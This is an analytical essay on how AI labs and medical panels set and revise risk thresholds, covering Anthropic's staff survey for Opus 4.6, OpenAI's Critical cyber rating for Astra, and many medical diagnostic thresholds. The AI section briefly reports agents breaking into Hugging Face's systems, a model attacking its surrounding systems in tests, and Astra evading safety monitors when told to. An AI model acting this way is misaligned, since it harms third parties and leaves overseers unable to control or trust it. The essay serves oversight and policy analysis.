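Opus 4.6 came closest to the old threshold. It scored so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that they could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the fullest account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations.

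The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 staff members had put the chance at 40%, each would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported unanimous agreement that the model fell short. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write in a percentage.

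Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

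Anthropic followed up only on survey answers that implied more risk. Staff can misread a question in either direction, so checking only those answers makes the overall result look safer. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening line that their answers would help rule the next safety level, ASL-4, in or out. One table covered abilities "we don't expect to see".

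METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately show this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a scientific field. Anthropic couldn't have had the evidence from public use when it released the model. Its decision seems to have been right, but the survey gave it little reason to be confident.

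Mowshowitz reached a similar view soon after the release. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he responded to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey with "Yikes", while adding that every other company's system was worse. In the second part of his review, he called the release correct but said that the process behind it "is breaking down". The employees knew the model better than any outsider, which is a good reason to ask them. But they also worked for a company that stood to lose if they answered yes, and many of them presumably owned shares in it.

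### Astra crosses the Critical line

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. On a benchmark of flaws disclosed between June and August, which Astra was unlikely to have seen in training, OpenAI reported that it scored 39%, against 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

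OpenAI could have argued against this rating, since whether browsers and operating systems count as "many" critical systems is a matter of judgment. The company made that judgment against its short-term commercial interest. It estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. It limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and warned ordinary customers that safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic has accepted similar burdens by running filters and access controls on its models to meet its ASL-3 standard for weapons risks.

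Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could continue developing a Critical model only if safeguards had brought the risk down to "high" and OpenAI had dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks uninstructed. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but described only the High standard in detail. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, pointed out this gap at the time in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI expected to fill it by updating the framework before any model became Critical.

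It doesn't appear to have done so. On 18 August OpenAI was still saying it would revise the framework, and the September announcements applied the 2025 wording. OpenAI instead worked out the new controls during August, while Astra was in development. It paused activities that didn't meet them and moved safety research to the secure systems first, but some Astra training and testing continued.

Whether this counts as a halt depends on when the duty began. If it began on 7 August, when OpenAI first suspected that Astra was Critical, the company paused only part of the work. If it began with the formal rating on 1 September, the new controls were already in place and little remained to halt. The 2023 wording covered models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but it required the safeguards only by the time a model reached that level.

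Part of the delay was a response to a security breach that didn't involve Astra, and would probably have happened without any threshold. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. It held back its largest training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after the formal rating.

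OpenAI also decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in about half of the runs. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. OpenAI later added that not observing failures did not prove that the model was reliable. Since monitoring was one of the main safeguards, another judge might have wanted more time.

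Self-interest doesn't explain OpenAI's Critical rating well, although the label does advertise the model's power to customers who want to defend their systems. It better explains what OpenAI did next. The company had applied its threshold strictly, but it had wide discretion over what crossing the threshold required, and it released the model to paying customers within days.

### Who checks from outside

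METR began its formal review of Anthropic's report on 6 March 2026, when Opus 4.6 was already on sale, and delivered its final versions on 27 April. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. By July, Anthropic's policy called for at least one expert, disinterested outside reviewer once its models reach the automated-research threshold. Anthropic also uses that threshold to define "highly capable" models in its rules on external review, so raising it can postpone outside scrutiny as well as stronger safeguards.

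On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside OpenAI to evaluate how well its models are aligned and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. The agreed protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and a procedure for disputes. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI still sets its thresholds and decides when a model has crossed one.

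## Medicine: how many people a new threshold adds, and who sat on the panels

When OpenAI and Anthropic revised their safety thresholds, outsiders could rarely tell how many models the change affected. Medical researchers can usually count the people a new threshold adds, because national surveys record the weight, blood pressure and cholesterol of thousands of people. Researchers can apply the old and new thresholds to the same people and compare how many count as patients under each.

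### Why a small change adds so many patients

Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin point out in *Changing The Rules* that many common diseases are defined by a numerical threshold. A person can have high blood pressure, high cholesterol, type 2 diabetes or thin bones without feeling ill. The measurements used to diagnose these conditions vary smoothly across the population, and mildly abnormal readings are far more common than extreme ones.

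Suppose doctors measure something in 1,000 adults and the readings form a bell curve, averaging 100, with about two-thirds of people within 15 points of the average. With a threshold of 130, doctors would diagnose 23 people as ill. Lowering it to 115 would raise the total to 159, and lowering it again to 100 would raise it to 500. The second 15-point cut adds 341 patients, compared with 136 for the first, because more people have readings close to the average.

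In 1999 Schwartz and Woloshin, both at Dartmouth Medical School, made the classic calculation of how many people new thresholds add. They applied old and new thresholds for four conditions to one national health survey carried out between 1988 and 1994. Meetings & Conventions' *Health Beat* (1999) summarised the results.

| Condition | Old threshold | New threshold | American adults added | Increase |
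|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (fasting blood sugar, mg/dl) | 140 | 126 | 1.7 million | 14% |
| High blood pressure (mmHg) | 160/100 | 140/90 | 13.5 million | 35% |
| High cholesterol (total, mg/dl) | 240 | 200 | 42.6 million | 86% |
| Overweight (body mass index) | about 27 | 25 | 29.5 million | 42% |

The new diabetes threshold was still well above a typical reading, so it added relatively few people. The new cholesterol threshold of 200 was about average for an American adult, and it raised the number of people with "high" cholesterol from roughly 50 million to 92 million.

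The four increases add up to 87 million new labels, but many people gained more than one or already had one. The share of adults with at least one of the conditions rose from 58% to 75%. Both counts cover the same people, so the whole increase came from the changes in definitions. The figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since they assume that doctors test everyone and adopt the new thresholds at once.

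Later thresholds covered even more people. Kaplan and Ganiats (2004), in *Prevalence and Cost Implications of Changing Definitions for CHD Risk Factors*, calculated that 97% of Americans aged 50 or over met at least one of three lowered thresholds for heart-disease risk. Järvinen (2015), in *Labelling people as 'High Risk'*, describes a European guideline that classified most Norwegian adults as at high risk of cardiovascular disease, although Norwegians are among the healthiest people in the world.

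### Obesity, counted two ways

The closest recent equivalent concerns obesity. Doctors have usually diagnosed it from body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, with a threshold of 30 for most people. In 2025 an expert commission convened by a Lancet journal proposed that a person with a BMI of 30 or more should also need one excessive measurement of waist size or body proportions to be diagnosed. Two such measurements would be enough at any BMI.

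Hwang and Laiteerapong (2026), in *Beyond BMI*, applied both definitions to the latest rounds of the American survey that Schwartz and Woloshin had used. They found that 42.9% of adults (101 million) were obese by BMI and 61.0% (144 million) by the new criteria. Adding the ratio of waist to hips, which the survey had only recently begun to collect, raised the figure to 76.9%. Under the new criteria, a waist more than half a person's height is excessive. That was true of 81% of adults, and any of them with one other excessive measurement counted as obese.

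Whether the new definition raises or lowers the obesity rate depends on which tests researchers use. *The impact of the Lancet Commission definition of obesity on its prevalence*, a Chinese study, required a large waist as well as a high BMI and did not count people on body measurements alone. Its obesity rate for men fell from 44.5% to 33.8%.

The commission also separated "clinical" obesity, which has already damaged an organ or limited daily life, from "preclinical" obesity, which has not. Hwang and Laiteerapong put clinical obesity at 56.4% of American adults in 2017–2020. *Unpacking adiposity* describes another team's estimate of 9.7% from the same round of the survey. Common complaints such as high blood pressure can count as organ damage, so the estimate depends heavily on how researchers decide whether excess fat caused them. The two teams used the same published definition and the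 same data, yet their estimates differed nearly sixfold. This suggests that an agreed wording may not settle what counts as AGI.

### What the added patients stand to gain

People just past a threshold have milder abnormalities than existing patients, so they are less likely to suffer the harm that treatment is meant to prevent. Some would never have suffered it, and diagnosing them is called overdiagnosis.

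Welch and colleagues estimate how many people benefit from treatment, using a 1998 trial of people with near-normal cholesterol. Over five years, about 5% of untreated people had a first major heart problem, compared with 3% of treated people. If those rates continued for 24 years, the average participant's remaining life expectancy, 22% of untreated people and 14% of treated people would have one. So for every 100 people treated, 8 would avoid a heart problem, 14 would have one anyway and 78 would not have had one even without treatment.

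This estimate probably overstates overdiagnosis, because it assumes a constant risk over 24 years, although heart disease becomes more common with age. If the average risk were twice as high, 14 people would benefit and 61 would be overdiagnosed. Either way, most people gain nothing, but many still benefit because the threshold adds 42 million patients.

Welch and colleagues make a weaker argument about diabetes. In a trial of more than 10,000 patients, 5% of those whose doctors pushed their blood sugar down to normal levels died within about three years, against 4% of those on standard treatment. Welch and colleagues conclude from this that doctors should not label people with nearly normal blood sugar as diabetic. But the participants already had diabetes and a high risk of heart disease, and the trial tested how hard to treat them, so it provides little evidence about mild cases treated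 gently.

Widening a definition can also make treatment look more successful than it is. Suppose 100 patients have a 10% risk of complications, and a new threshold adds 86 people with a 2% risk. The average risk falls to 6.3% even if treatment does nothing for anyone. Bandovas, Leal and colleagues (2022), in *Broadening risk factor or disease definition as a driver for overdiagnosis*, describe this effect and advise studying the newly labelled people's outcomes separately. A panel that looks only at the average could wrongly conclude that its revision helped patients.

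### Osteoporosis and the price of treatment

Osteoporosis, or thinning of the bones, shows how people can disagree about a threshold while accepting the same facts. Doctors express bone density as a T-score, the number of standard deviations a patient is above or below the average young woman. In 1994, a World Health Organization (WHO) group set the diagnostic threshold at −2.5. *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* describes this as a pragmatic compromise between missing too many people who would break a bone and labelling too many who wouldn't. Fracture risk roughly doubles with each standard deviation decrease in bone density, so a woman at −2.0 has about 70% of the risk of a woman at −2.5, and there is no natural point at which to set the threshold.

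In 2003 the National Osteoporosis Foundation, an American charity, advised treating women with T-scores below −2.0. Welch and colleagues estimate that moving the threshold from −2.5 to −2.0 added 6.7 million American women to the group advised to have treatment. The argument for the change was that most hip fractures happen to women above −2.5. *Management of postmenopausal osteoporosis*, a recent paper that argues for a wider definition, says that 80% of postmenopausal women who break a bone do not meet the WHO threshold.

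The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained this pattern decades ago. Most cases of a disease can come from the many people at modest risk. Suppose that, of 1,000 older women, 100 fall below the threshold and have a 20% risk of breaking a bone in the next ten years, while the other 900 have a 9% risk. The 100 will have 20 fractures and the 900 will have 81, or 80% of the total. A drug that prevents a third of fractures but seriously harms 2% of users would prevent about 7 fractures and harm 2 women among the 100. Among the 900, it would prevent 27 fractures and harm 18 women.

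Someone who wants to prevent fractures will focus on the 27, while someone worried about overtreatment will focus on the 18. Weighing the two numbers means deciding how bad a fracture is compared with the side effect. According to Bandovas and colleagues, Rose wanted to reduce risk across the whole population rather than lower diagnostic thresholds.

A fall in a drug's price can also justify treating more people, without any new medical evidence. Welch and colleagues used another trial, of women with near-normal bone density, to estimate that treating 100 of them for 18 years would prevent fractures in 5. If the drug cost $300 a year, that would come to $108,000 for each woman helped, and treating all 6.7 million would cost about $2 billion a year. At $60 a year, the cost for each woman helped would be $21,600.

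*Management of postmenopausal osteoporosis* argues that treatment thresholds should vary with the cost and safety of the drugs, while the definition of the disease should not. The foundation later moved towards this approach by recommending treatment for women with scores below −1.0 only if they also had more than a 3% chance of breaking a hip within ten years. Welch and colleagues call this a step forward but suspect that busy doctors will skip the calculation and treat every woman below −1.0, which would include nearly all older women.

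### Who sat on the panels

Moynihan and colleagues did the best-known study of the experts who change disease definitions. They started with the ten most expensive adult diseases in the United States and the drugs on which Americans spent most, then excluded conditions that were too broad, such as back problems. For each condition, they looked for the latest publication since 2000 in which a panel with American backing made a decision about the definition. If that panel left the definition unchanged, they also looked for the latest publication in which a panel changed it. This gave them 16 publications from 15 panels, covering 14 conditions.

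The six researchers judged that ten of the publications widened a definition, one narrowed it, and five had an unclear effect. Some panels created an early category, such as "pre-hypertension" for people with slightly raised blood pressure. Others lowered the diagnostic threshold directly, as the depression panel did by removing a rule that had excluded recently bereaved people. The rest changed the testing required, for example by allowing doctors to diagnose multiple sclerosis from a single scan.

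Six of the 15 panels briefly mentioned possible harms, and none assessed them rigorously. The panel on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) noted that more people would receive the diagnosis but expected the increase to be negligible. The panel on chronic lung disease had warned of overdiagnosis in an earlier edition of its report but dropped the word from the new one. The panels' failure to assess harms is the study's most useful finding, because readers can check it in the documents without judging anyone's motives.

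Fourteen panels disclosed their members' interests. On average, 75% of members had financial ties to drug, device or similar companies, typically to seven each. People with ties led 12 of the panels. The companies with the most connections usually sold or were developing a treatment for the panel's condition. GSK, which makes asthma drugs, had ties to 20 of the 24 members of one asthma panel. Three makers of blood-pressure drugs each had ties to eight of the 11 members of the panel that created the category of pre-hypertension.

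Moynihan and colleagues say their data can't show that the ties caused the widening. They took one snapshot of panels that had revised a definition and had no comparable group without ties. Ten of the 16 publications, or 63%, widened a definition. The ties would look important if only 20% of panels without them had done the same, but would explain nothing if about 63% had.

Even a comparison group might mislead, because drug development could produce both the industry ties and the wider definition. When companies develop drugs for a disease, they pay its leading specialists for advice and trials. The same trials produce evidence that treating milder cases helps, which is a good reason to lower the threshold. Moynihan and colleagues also chose conditions partly by drug spending, which makes this situation more likely in their sample.

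Their own figures show no sign that panels with more ties widened definitions more often. They give the share of members with ties for 12 panels. Of the six with the highest shares (88% to 100%), two widened a definition, one narrowed it and three had an unclear effect. All six with lower shares (49% to 83%) published at least one change that widened a definition. If ties led panels to widen definitions, we would expect the opposite, but 12 panels are too few to establish a pattern, and the difference nearly vanishes if the unclear changes were really widenings.

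The panel that narrowed a definition worked on anaemia in kidney disease, and 15 of its 17 members had ties to industry. Moynihan and colleagues also cite research that found no significant correlation between FDA advisers' financial conflicts and their votes.

The 2025 obesity commission had 56 authors, and 47 of them had declared conflicts of interest, according to a count by the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle. All eight members of the steering committee had financial ties to drug companies, and 38 authors named Novo Nordisk, which sells the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The commission's definition greatly increased the number of people who count as obese, as critics of these ties would expect.

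But the commission also advised doctors to treat preclinical obesity with drugs or surgery only in selected cases. Fourman, Awwad and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of a New Obesity Definition Among the All of Us Cohort*, studied 301,026 American adults and found that 57,068 people who qualified for weight-loss drugs under existing rules did not have clinical obesity. Another 15,495 had clinical obesity but did not qualify. If doctors restricted the drugs to clinical cases, far more people would lose access than gain it. The commission's treatment advice is therefore hard to explain as a favour to the companies, though a wider label may still help them in the long run.

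There is also some evidence that the new definition identifies people at real risk. Over a median of four years, the people it added developed diabetes about twice as often as people without obesity, and had about 1.5 times the rate of heart attacks, strokes and heart failure, after adjustment for age and other differences. People with preclinical obesity had more diabetes but no clear increase in deaths. This is better evidence for labelling them as at risk than for treating them as ill. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, declined to co-sponsor the commission's report and used *Defining disease or delaying care* (2026) to suggest changes.

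### The psychiatrists' manual

Psychiatry has few blood tests or scans to settle a diagnosis, so the wording of its definitions matters more. American psychiatrists rely on the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), published by the American Psychiatric Association, and insurers and courts use it too.

After critics complained that the American Psychiatric Association had published no financial disclosures for the fourth edition of its diagnostic manual (DSM-IV), it required them for the fifth, published in 2013. *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) found that disclosure had not reduced the ties. In the task force overseeing DSM-5, 69% of members reported links to the drug industry, compared with 57% for DSM-IV. Some of this rise may reflect better reporting, since the researchers had to find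 the earlier ties themselves.

The ties were most common on panels for conditions that doctors treat first with drugs. Of the mood disorders panel, 67% had them, as did 83% of the psychotic disorders panel and all seven members of the sleep disorders panel. This pattern could arise because companies cultivate the people who define their markets, or equally because experts on conditions treated with drugs tend to work on drug trials.

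The disclosures were also incomplete. Members could receive up to $10,000 a year from industry and hold up to $50,000 in drug-company shares, and they did not have to say how much they had received. Research grants without conditions were exempt. No member reported belonging to a speakers' bureau, in which a company pays doctors to give talks about its products. But when Cosgrove and Krimsky searched elsewhere, they found that 15% of the 141 members had disclosed belonging to one or sitting on a company's advisory board.

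Since then, the American government's Open Payments database has made it possible to check payments without relying on the recipients. In *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR*, Davis, Diianni and colleagues used it to examine 92 American doctors who worked on the 2022 revision of the manual. According to a summary of the paper by the NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service, 60% had received industry money between 2016 and 2019, about £11.2 million in total. That averages roughly £200,000 for each doctor paid, though a few large sums could account for much of the total.

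This is stronger evidence of the ties than the earlier studies had, because companies report the payments, but it is no better evidence that the ties affected the manual. To show that, researchers would need to compare what paid and unpaid members proposed, or how they voted.

### Why definitions widen without anyone being paid

Most leading specialists have worked with companies. Moynihan and colleagues cite a review that found conflicts of interest among 56% to 87% of people who write clinical guidelines in general. Their own average for panels that changed definitions, 75%, falls within that range, so these panels may just resemble the profession. A panel without company ties might also lack people who had run the relevant trials.

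Lower thresholds can also do a great deal of good. Even *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* accepts that finding high blood pressure early can improve health. *Widening Disease Definitions* (Doust, Treadwell and Bell, 2021) describes the belief that earlier diagnosis prevents serious illness as a strong driver of these changes. A specialist who regularly treats strokes will remember the patients whom an earlier diagnosis might have saved, but will seldom meet the people who took a drug for 20 years without benefit. Welch and colleagues, who sharply criticize the role of money, also think many panel members are "true believers".

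Professional interests can push a panel in the same direction as financial ones. In 1998 an American government task force redefined overweight as a BMI of 25, the change in Schwartz and Woloshin's table. *Obesity, the Endocannabinoid System, and Bias Arising from Pharmaceutical Sponsorship* reports that nearly 90% of the task force's members had ties to the weight-loss industry, and that critics accused it of relying on its own members' studies. A researcher who has spent a career on a risk factor gains standing when a panel declares it a disease, even if no company has paid them. The task force's chair said that drug companies had "no influence over what I say" and that their money came through a company that ran medical courses.

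A diagnosis can spread widely with no change to its written definition, as autism did in the United States. Monitors there identified 6.7 cases per 1,000 children in 2000 and 14.5 in 2012. The fourth edition of the DSM, published in 1994, was in force throughout those years, so a new edition can't explain the increase. Bandovas and colleagues attribute much of the longer rise to repeated widening of the definition. Their second explanation fits this period better, which is that doctors and schools were looking harder for autism and found it in children they would once have passed over.

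## Medicine: threshold changes that were tested, contested or refused

Autism's written definition stayed the same while diagnoses rose, so there was no proposal to test or vote on. For high blood pressure, diabetes in pregnancy and Alzheimer's disease, panels published specific new thresholds, which other doctors tested, contested or refused to use.

| Condition | Old threshold | New threshold | Who proposed it | Present position |
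|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 140/90 | 130/80 (2017) | Two American heart associations and nine other bodies | The US uses the new threshold and Europe the old one |
| Diabetes in pregnancy | Two abnormal readings on a second-stage test | One abnormal reading on a single test (2010) | An international association of diabetes researchers | Professional bodies disagree |
| Alzheimer's disease | Symptoms, supported by tests | An abnormal test alone (2024) | A work group sponsored by the Alzheimer's Association | A rival group still requires symptoms |

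### High blood pressure

Doctors record blood pressure as two numbers, the systolic pressure when the heart beats and the diastolic pressure between beats. Until 2017, American doctors diagnosed high blood pressure, or hypertension, if the first number reached 140 or the second reached 90. That year Whelton, Carey and colleagues (2017) lowered the threshold to 130/80 in a guideline for the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and nine other professional bodies. By their estimate, 46% of American adults had hypertension under the new definition, compared with 32% under the old one. Among men aged 20 to 44, the share rose from 11% to 30%.

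The guideline recommended drugs for less than a third of the people it newly labelled. Of every 100 American adults, 13.7 gained the label, and the guideline advised 9.4 of them to change their diet and habits without taking drugs. More than half of the other 4.3 already qualified for drugs under the old guideline, mainly because of diabetes or kidney disease, so the share of adults advised to take drugs rose only from 34.3% to 36.2%.

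Whelton and colleagues had two kinds of evidence. The first was studies that followed large populations, which showed that the risk of heart disease and stroke climbs steadily with blood pressure, starting well below 140. People with readings of 130–139/85–89 had 1.5 to 2 times the risk of people below 120/80. As with bone density, those studies show no natural place to set the threshold.

The other evidence came mainly from the Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial (SPRINT), funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its researchers enrolled 9,361 people aged 50 or over who had a systolic pressure of at least 130 and a raised risk of heart disease, but no diabetes or previous stroke. They randomly assigned half to a systolic target below 120 and the rest to the usual target below 140. The NIH stopped the treatment early, after a little over three years, because the group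 with the lower target was doing clearly better.

*Final Report of a Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control* (2021) reports that the rate of heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and related events was 1.77% a year with the lower target and 2.40% with the usual one. At those rates, treating about 160 people to the lower target for a year prevents one such event. The death rate from any cause was 1.06% a year with the lower target and 1.41% with the usual one. The lower target also caused more fainting, kidney injury and dangerously low blood pressure. Investigators linked serious harm to the treatment in 4.7% of the lower-target group and 2.5% of the usual-target group.

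SPRINT compared two treatment targets and did not test a diagnostic threshold. Its participants were also unlike most of the people whom the new threshold added. They were 68 on average, and about 90% already took blood-pressure drugs. A healthy 35-year-old man with a reading of 132/78 was reclassified as hypertensive in 2017, but he could not have joined SPRINT. The trial is strong evidence for treating older people at high risk more intensively, but it provides almost no evidence about whether that man benefits from a diagnosis.

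#### The panel's interests

The 2017 guideline is evidence against the view that drug money explains why disease definitions widen. None of the 21 members of the writing committee reported a relationship with industry, and the ACC and AHA paid for the work without commercial support. Two drug companies donated some of SPRINT's medicines but had no other role in the trial. By contrast, most members of the 2003 panel in the study by Moynihan and colleagues had ties to makers of blood-pressure drugs. That panel called readings of 120–139/80–89 "pre-hypertension" but left the threshold for hypertension at 140/90. The 2017 committee, whose members reported no ties, reclassified the upper half of that range as hypertension.

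Drug companies could still profit from the decision. The guideline also lowered the target for people already on treatment, so the share of them above their target rose from 39% to 53%. In SPRINT, people with the lower target took an average of 2.8 blood-pressure drugs, compared with 1.8 in the other group. But the companies' potential gain doesn't by itself explain the panel's decision, and nobody has found a connection between the two.

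The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) objected to what it called "intellectual conflicts." Whelton had chaired SPRINT's steering committee before chairing the guideline committee, and two other members had also helped lead the trial. AAFP complained that the guideline's conflict rules covered only ties to industry. The committee's one precaution was to have its vice chair, Robert Carey, lead the discussions of SPRINT.

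The AAFP gave other reasons for declining to endorse the guideline. The committee made more than 100 recommendations but commissioned a systematic review, a structured search of all the relevant research, for only four questions. That review did not assess the harms of lower targets. The AAFP also thought the committee gave SPRINT too much weight and other trials too little. A similar trial in 4,733 people with diabetes compared the same two targets and found no significant reduction in heart attacks, strokes and deaths combined. Across the trials, the AAFP saw a possible small benefit from lower targets for heart disease and strokes but none for overall deaths.

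Stopping a trial early tends to exaggerate the benefit, because researchers stop when the gap between the groups is wide, and luck may have widened it. SPRINT's final report included events that the researchers had not finished checking in 2015, and the benefit remained. This addresses the concern about incomplete counting but doesn't remove the bias from stopping early.

*AAFP Publishes Practice Guideline With Blood Pressure Targets for Adults With Hypertension* (Lin, 2022) reports that the AAFP and other primary care groups refused to join the panel they criticised because they were worried about conflicts of interest and departures from recommended methods. Their absence left the panel with fewer people inclined to argue for the old threshold. The groups preferred a 2014 guideline from an earlier panel, which had raised a threshold by advising drugs for most older adults only from 150/90.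 American Family Physician's *Policy and Health Issues in the News* (2018) quotes the head of the AAFP's review commission as saying that the commission had judged both guidelines by the same criteria.

#### After 2017

The ACC and AHA kept the 130/80 threshold when they revised the guideline in 2025, but they recommended drugs for more of the people who cross it. ACC (2025) recommends drugs for people with readings of 130–139/80–89 and a low risk of heart disease if three to six months of healthier living don't bring the reading down. The 2017 change had looked modest because it exempted these people from drugs.

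Researchers disagree about how many people the new guideline affects. *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines* (Sayed, Peterson and Navar, 2026) estimated that another 19.4 million adults could qualify for drugs if they failed to lower their blood pressure by other means. *Shifting Thresholds* (Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues, 2026) put the net increase at about 400,000. The gap seems to come from the people who must try changing their habits first, because Sayed and colleagues also found almost no change in the number who should start drugs at once (33.2 million, against 33.6 million before). If a quarter of the 19.4 million lowered their blood pressure without drugs, the guideline would still add about 14.6 million people to drug treatment.

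The ACC supports the new advice by arguing that raised blood pressure in early or middle life predicts heart disease later, and that people who develop hypertension before 45 have more than twice the usual risk. This evidence is observational, because a trial following low-risk 35-year-olds until they had heart attacks would take decades. The 2025 change is therefore based on weaker evidence than the more intensive treatment of high-risk people in 2017, although it could add far more patients.

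The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline kept the definition of hypertension at 140/90 but added a category of "elevated" blood pressure for readings of 120–139/70–89 (ESC, 2024). One of the guideline's chairs, quoted by ESC, explained that risk rises on a continuous scale and does not divide people into those with hypertension and those without. A reading of 115/75 is normal under the American definition but elevated under the European one, while 135/75 counts as hypertension only under the American definition.

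The definition of hypertension matters less for treatment than it used to. Van den Born (2026) found that American, European and international guidelines still define it differently but all favour earlier treatment and lower targets, especially for people at high risk. The AAFP's 2022 guideline set a standard target of below 140/90, with the option of a slightly lower one. The AHA's chief medical officer for prevention, a family physician, asked a council of the Texas Academy of Family Physicians to endorse a new blood-pressure guideline, but the council postponed the question (TAFP, 2026).

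### Diabetes in pregnancy

Gestational diabetes is high blood sugar that develops during pregnancy. It raises the chance of an unusually large baby, a caesarean birth and dangerously high blood pressure in the mother. In the usual American test, a woman drinks a sugar solution without fasting, and if her blood sugar is high an hour later, she returns for a longer test with a stronger drink. In 2010 the International Association of Diabetes and Pregnancy Study Groups proposed replacing both steps with a single test after an overnight fast.

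*Predictive value of OGTT parameters and clinical markers in gestational diabetes mellitus*, which reports a Turkish trial of 1,439 women, sets out both methods.

| | Two-step test | One-step test |
|---|---|---|
| First screen | 50 g of sugar, no fasting; continue if 140 mg/dl or more after an hour | None |
| Sugar in the diagnostic test | 100 g | 75 g |
| Fasting threshold | 95 mg/dl | 92 mg/dl |
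| Threshold after one hour | 180 | 180 |
| Threshold after two hours | 155 | 153 |
| Threshold after three hours | 140 | Not measured |
| Abnormal readings needed | Two | One |

The thresholds hardly differ. The one-step test produces more diagnoses mostly because it has no initial screen and requires only one abnormal reading. A woman with a fasting level of 93 and normal readings afterwards has gestational diabetes under the one-step test, but she would probably never have reached the second stage of the two-step test. Studies reviewed in *Application of One-Step IADPSG Versus Two-Step Diagnostic Criteria for Gestational Diabetes* (Brown and Wyckoff, 2017) found anything from almost no increase in diagnoses to nearly four times as many, depending on the population and the earlier criteria.

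#### The case for and against the proposal

The older thresholds predicted which mothers would later develop diabetes. The association wanted thresholds that predicted harm to the pregnancy, and it used HAPO, a study that measured the blood sugar of 25,505 women at 15 centres in nine countries and recorded how their births went. *Screening for Gestational Diabetes during the COVID-19 Pandemic* lists HAPO's main outcomes, including large babies, first caesareans and low blood sugar in the newborn.

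HAPO found that the risks rose smoothly with the mother's blood sugar, with no sudden jump, according to *Trends in National Canadian Guideline Recommendations for the Screening and Diagnosis*. The association therefore had to choose how much extra risk was enough for a diagnosis. It set the thresholds where the odds of a bad outcome were 1.75 times those of women with average blood sugar, according to *Early Gestational Diabetes Mellitus*. If it had chosen twice the odds, far fewer women would have been diagnosed, and the data would have supported that choice equally well.

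Supporters pointed out that women identified only by the new criteria had worse pregnancy outcomes than women with normal blood sugar. *Gestational Diabetes Mellitus* describes an analysis of 29,983 pregnancies in which high blood pressure and large babies were more common among these women. *Screening and diagnosis of gestational diabetes mellitus* summarises another study, in which women diagnosed and treated under the new criteria had fewer caesareans and fewer large babies than women diagnosed under the old ones. But that study did not assign women to the two methods at random, so other differences in care could explain the result.

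The American Diabetes Association endorsed the one-step test for gestational diabetes in 2011. In 2013 the NIH convened a consensus panel of members who had not taken sides. The panel expected the one-step test to raise the share of pregnant women diagnosed from about 5–6% to 15–20%. It declined to recommend the change because it lacked good evidence that the additional women diagnosed or their babies would do better, while the costs, extra appointments and anxiety were predictable. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists also kept the two-step test.

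#### Randomizing the criteria

At that time, *Scientific Evidence for Different Options for GDM Screening and Management* found only three randomized trials comparing the two tests. The one-step test led to more diagnoses in two of them (14.5% against 6%, and 4.3% against none) and made no difference in the third. All three were too small to show whether the one-step test led to healthier births.

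Teresa Hillier and colleagues published a much larger trial in 2021, run at Kaiser Permanente, an American health system. They randomly assigned 23,792 pregnant women to one of the two tests and then let doctors treat anyone who was diagnosed. The trial therefore tested the whole decision to use a threshold, including the extra diagnoses, the treatment that follows and any harm it does. The one-step test diagnosed 16.5% of women and the two-step test 8.5%, but birth outcomes were almost the same in both groups. In the one-step group, 8.9% of babies were large, 24.0% of births were first caesareans and 13.6% of mothers developed high blood pressure. The corresponding figures in the two-step group were 9.2%, 24.6% and 13.5%.

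Supporters of the one-step test replied that only about two-thirds of the women assigned to it took it, while more than 90% of the other group took their assigned test. They also argued that averages over all pregnancies can hide a benefit to a few women, and the arithmetic supports them. If treatment halved the risk of a large baby, from 18% to 9%, for the 8 extra women diagnosed in every 100, it would prevent 0.7 large babies per 100 pregnancies. With about 11,900 women in each group, chance would typically shift the difference by about 0.4 percentage points, so even this large trial could have missed such a benefit.

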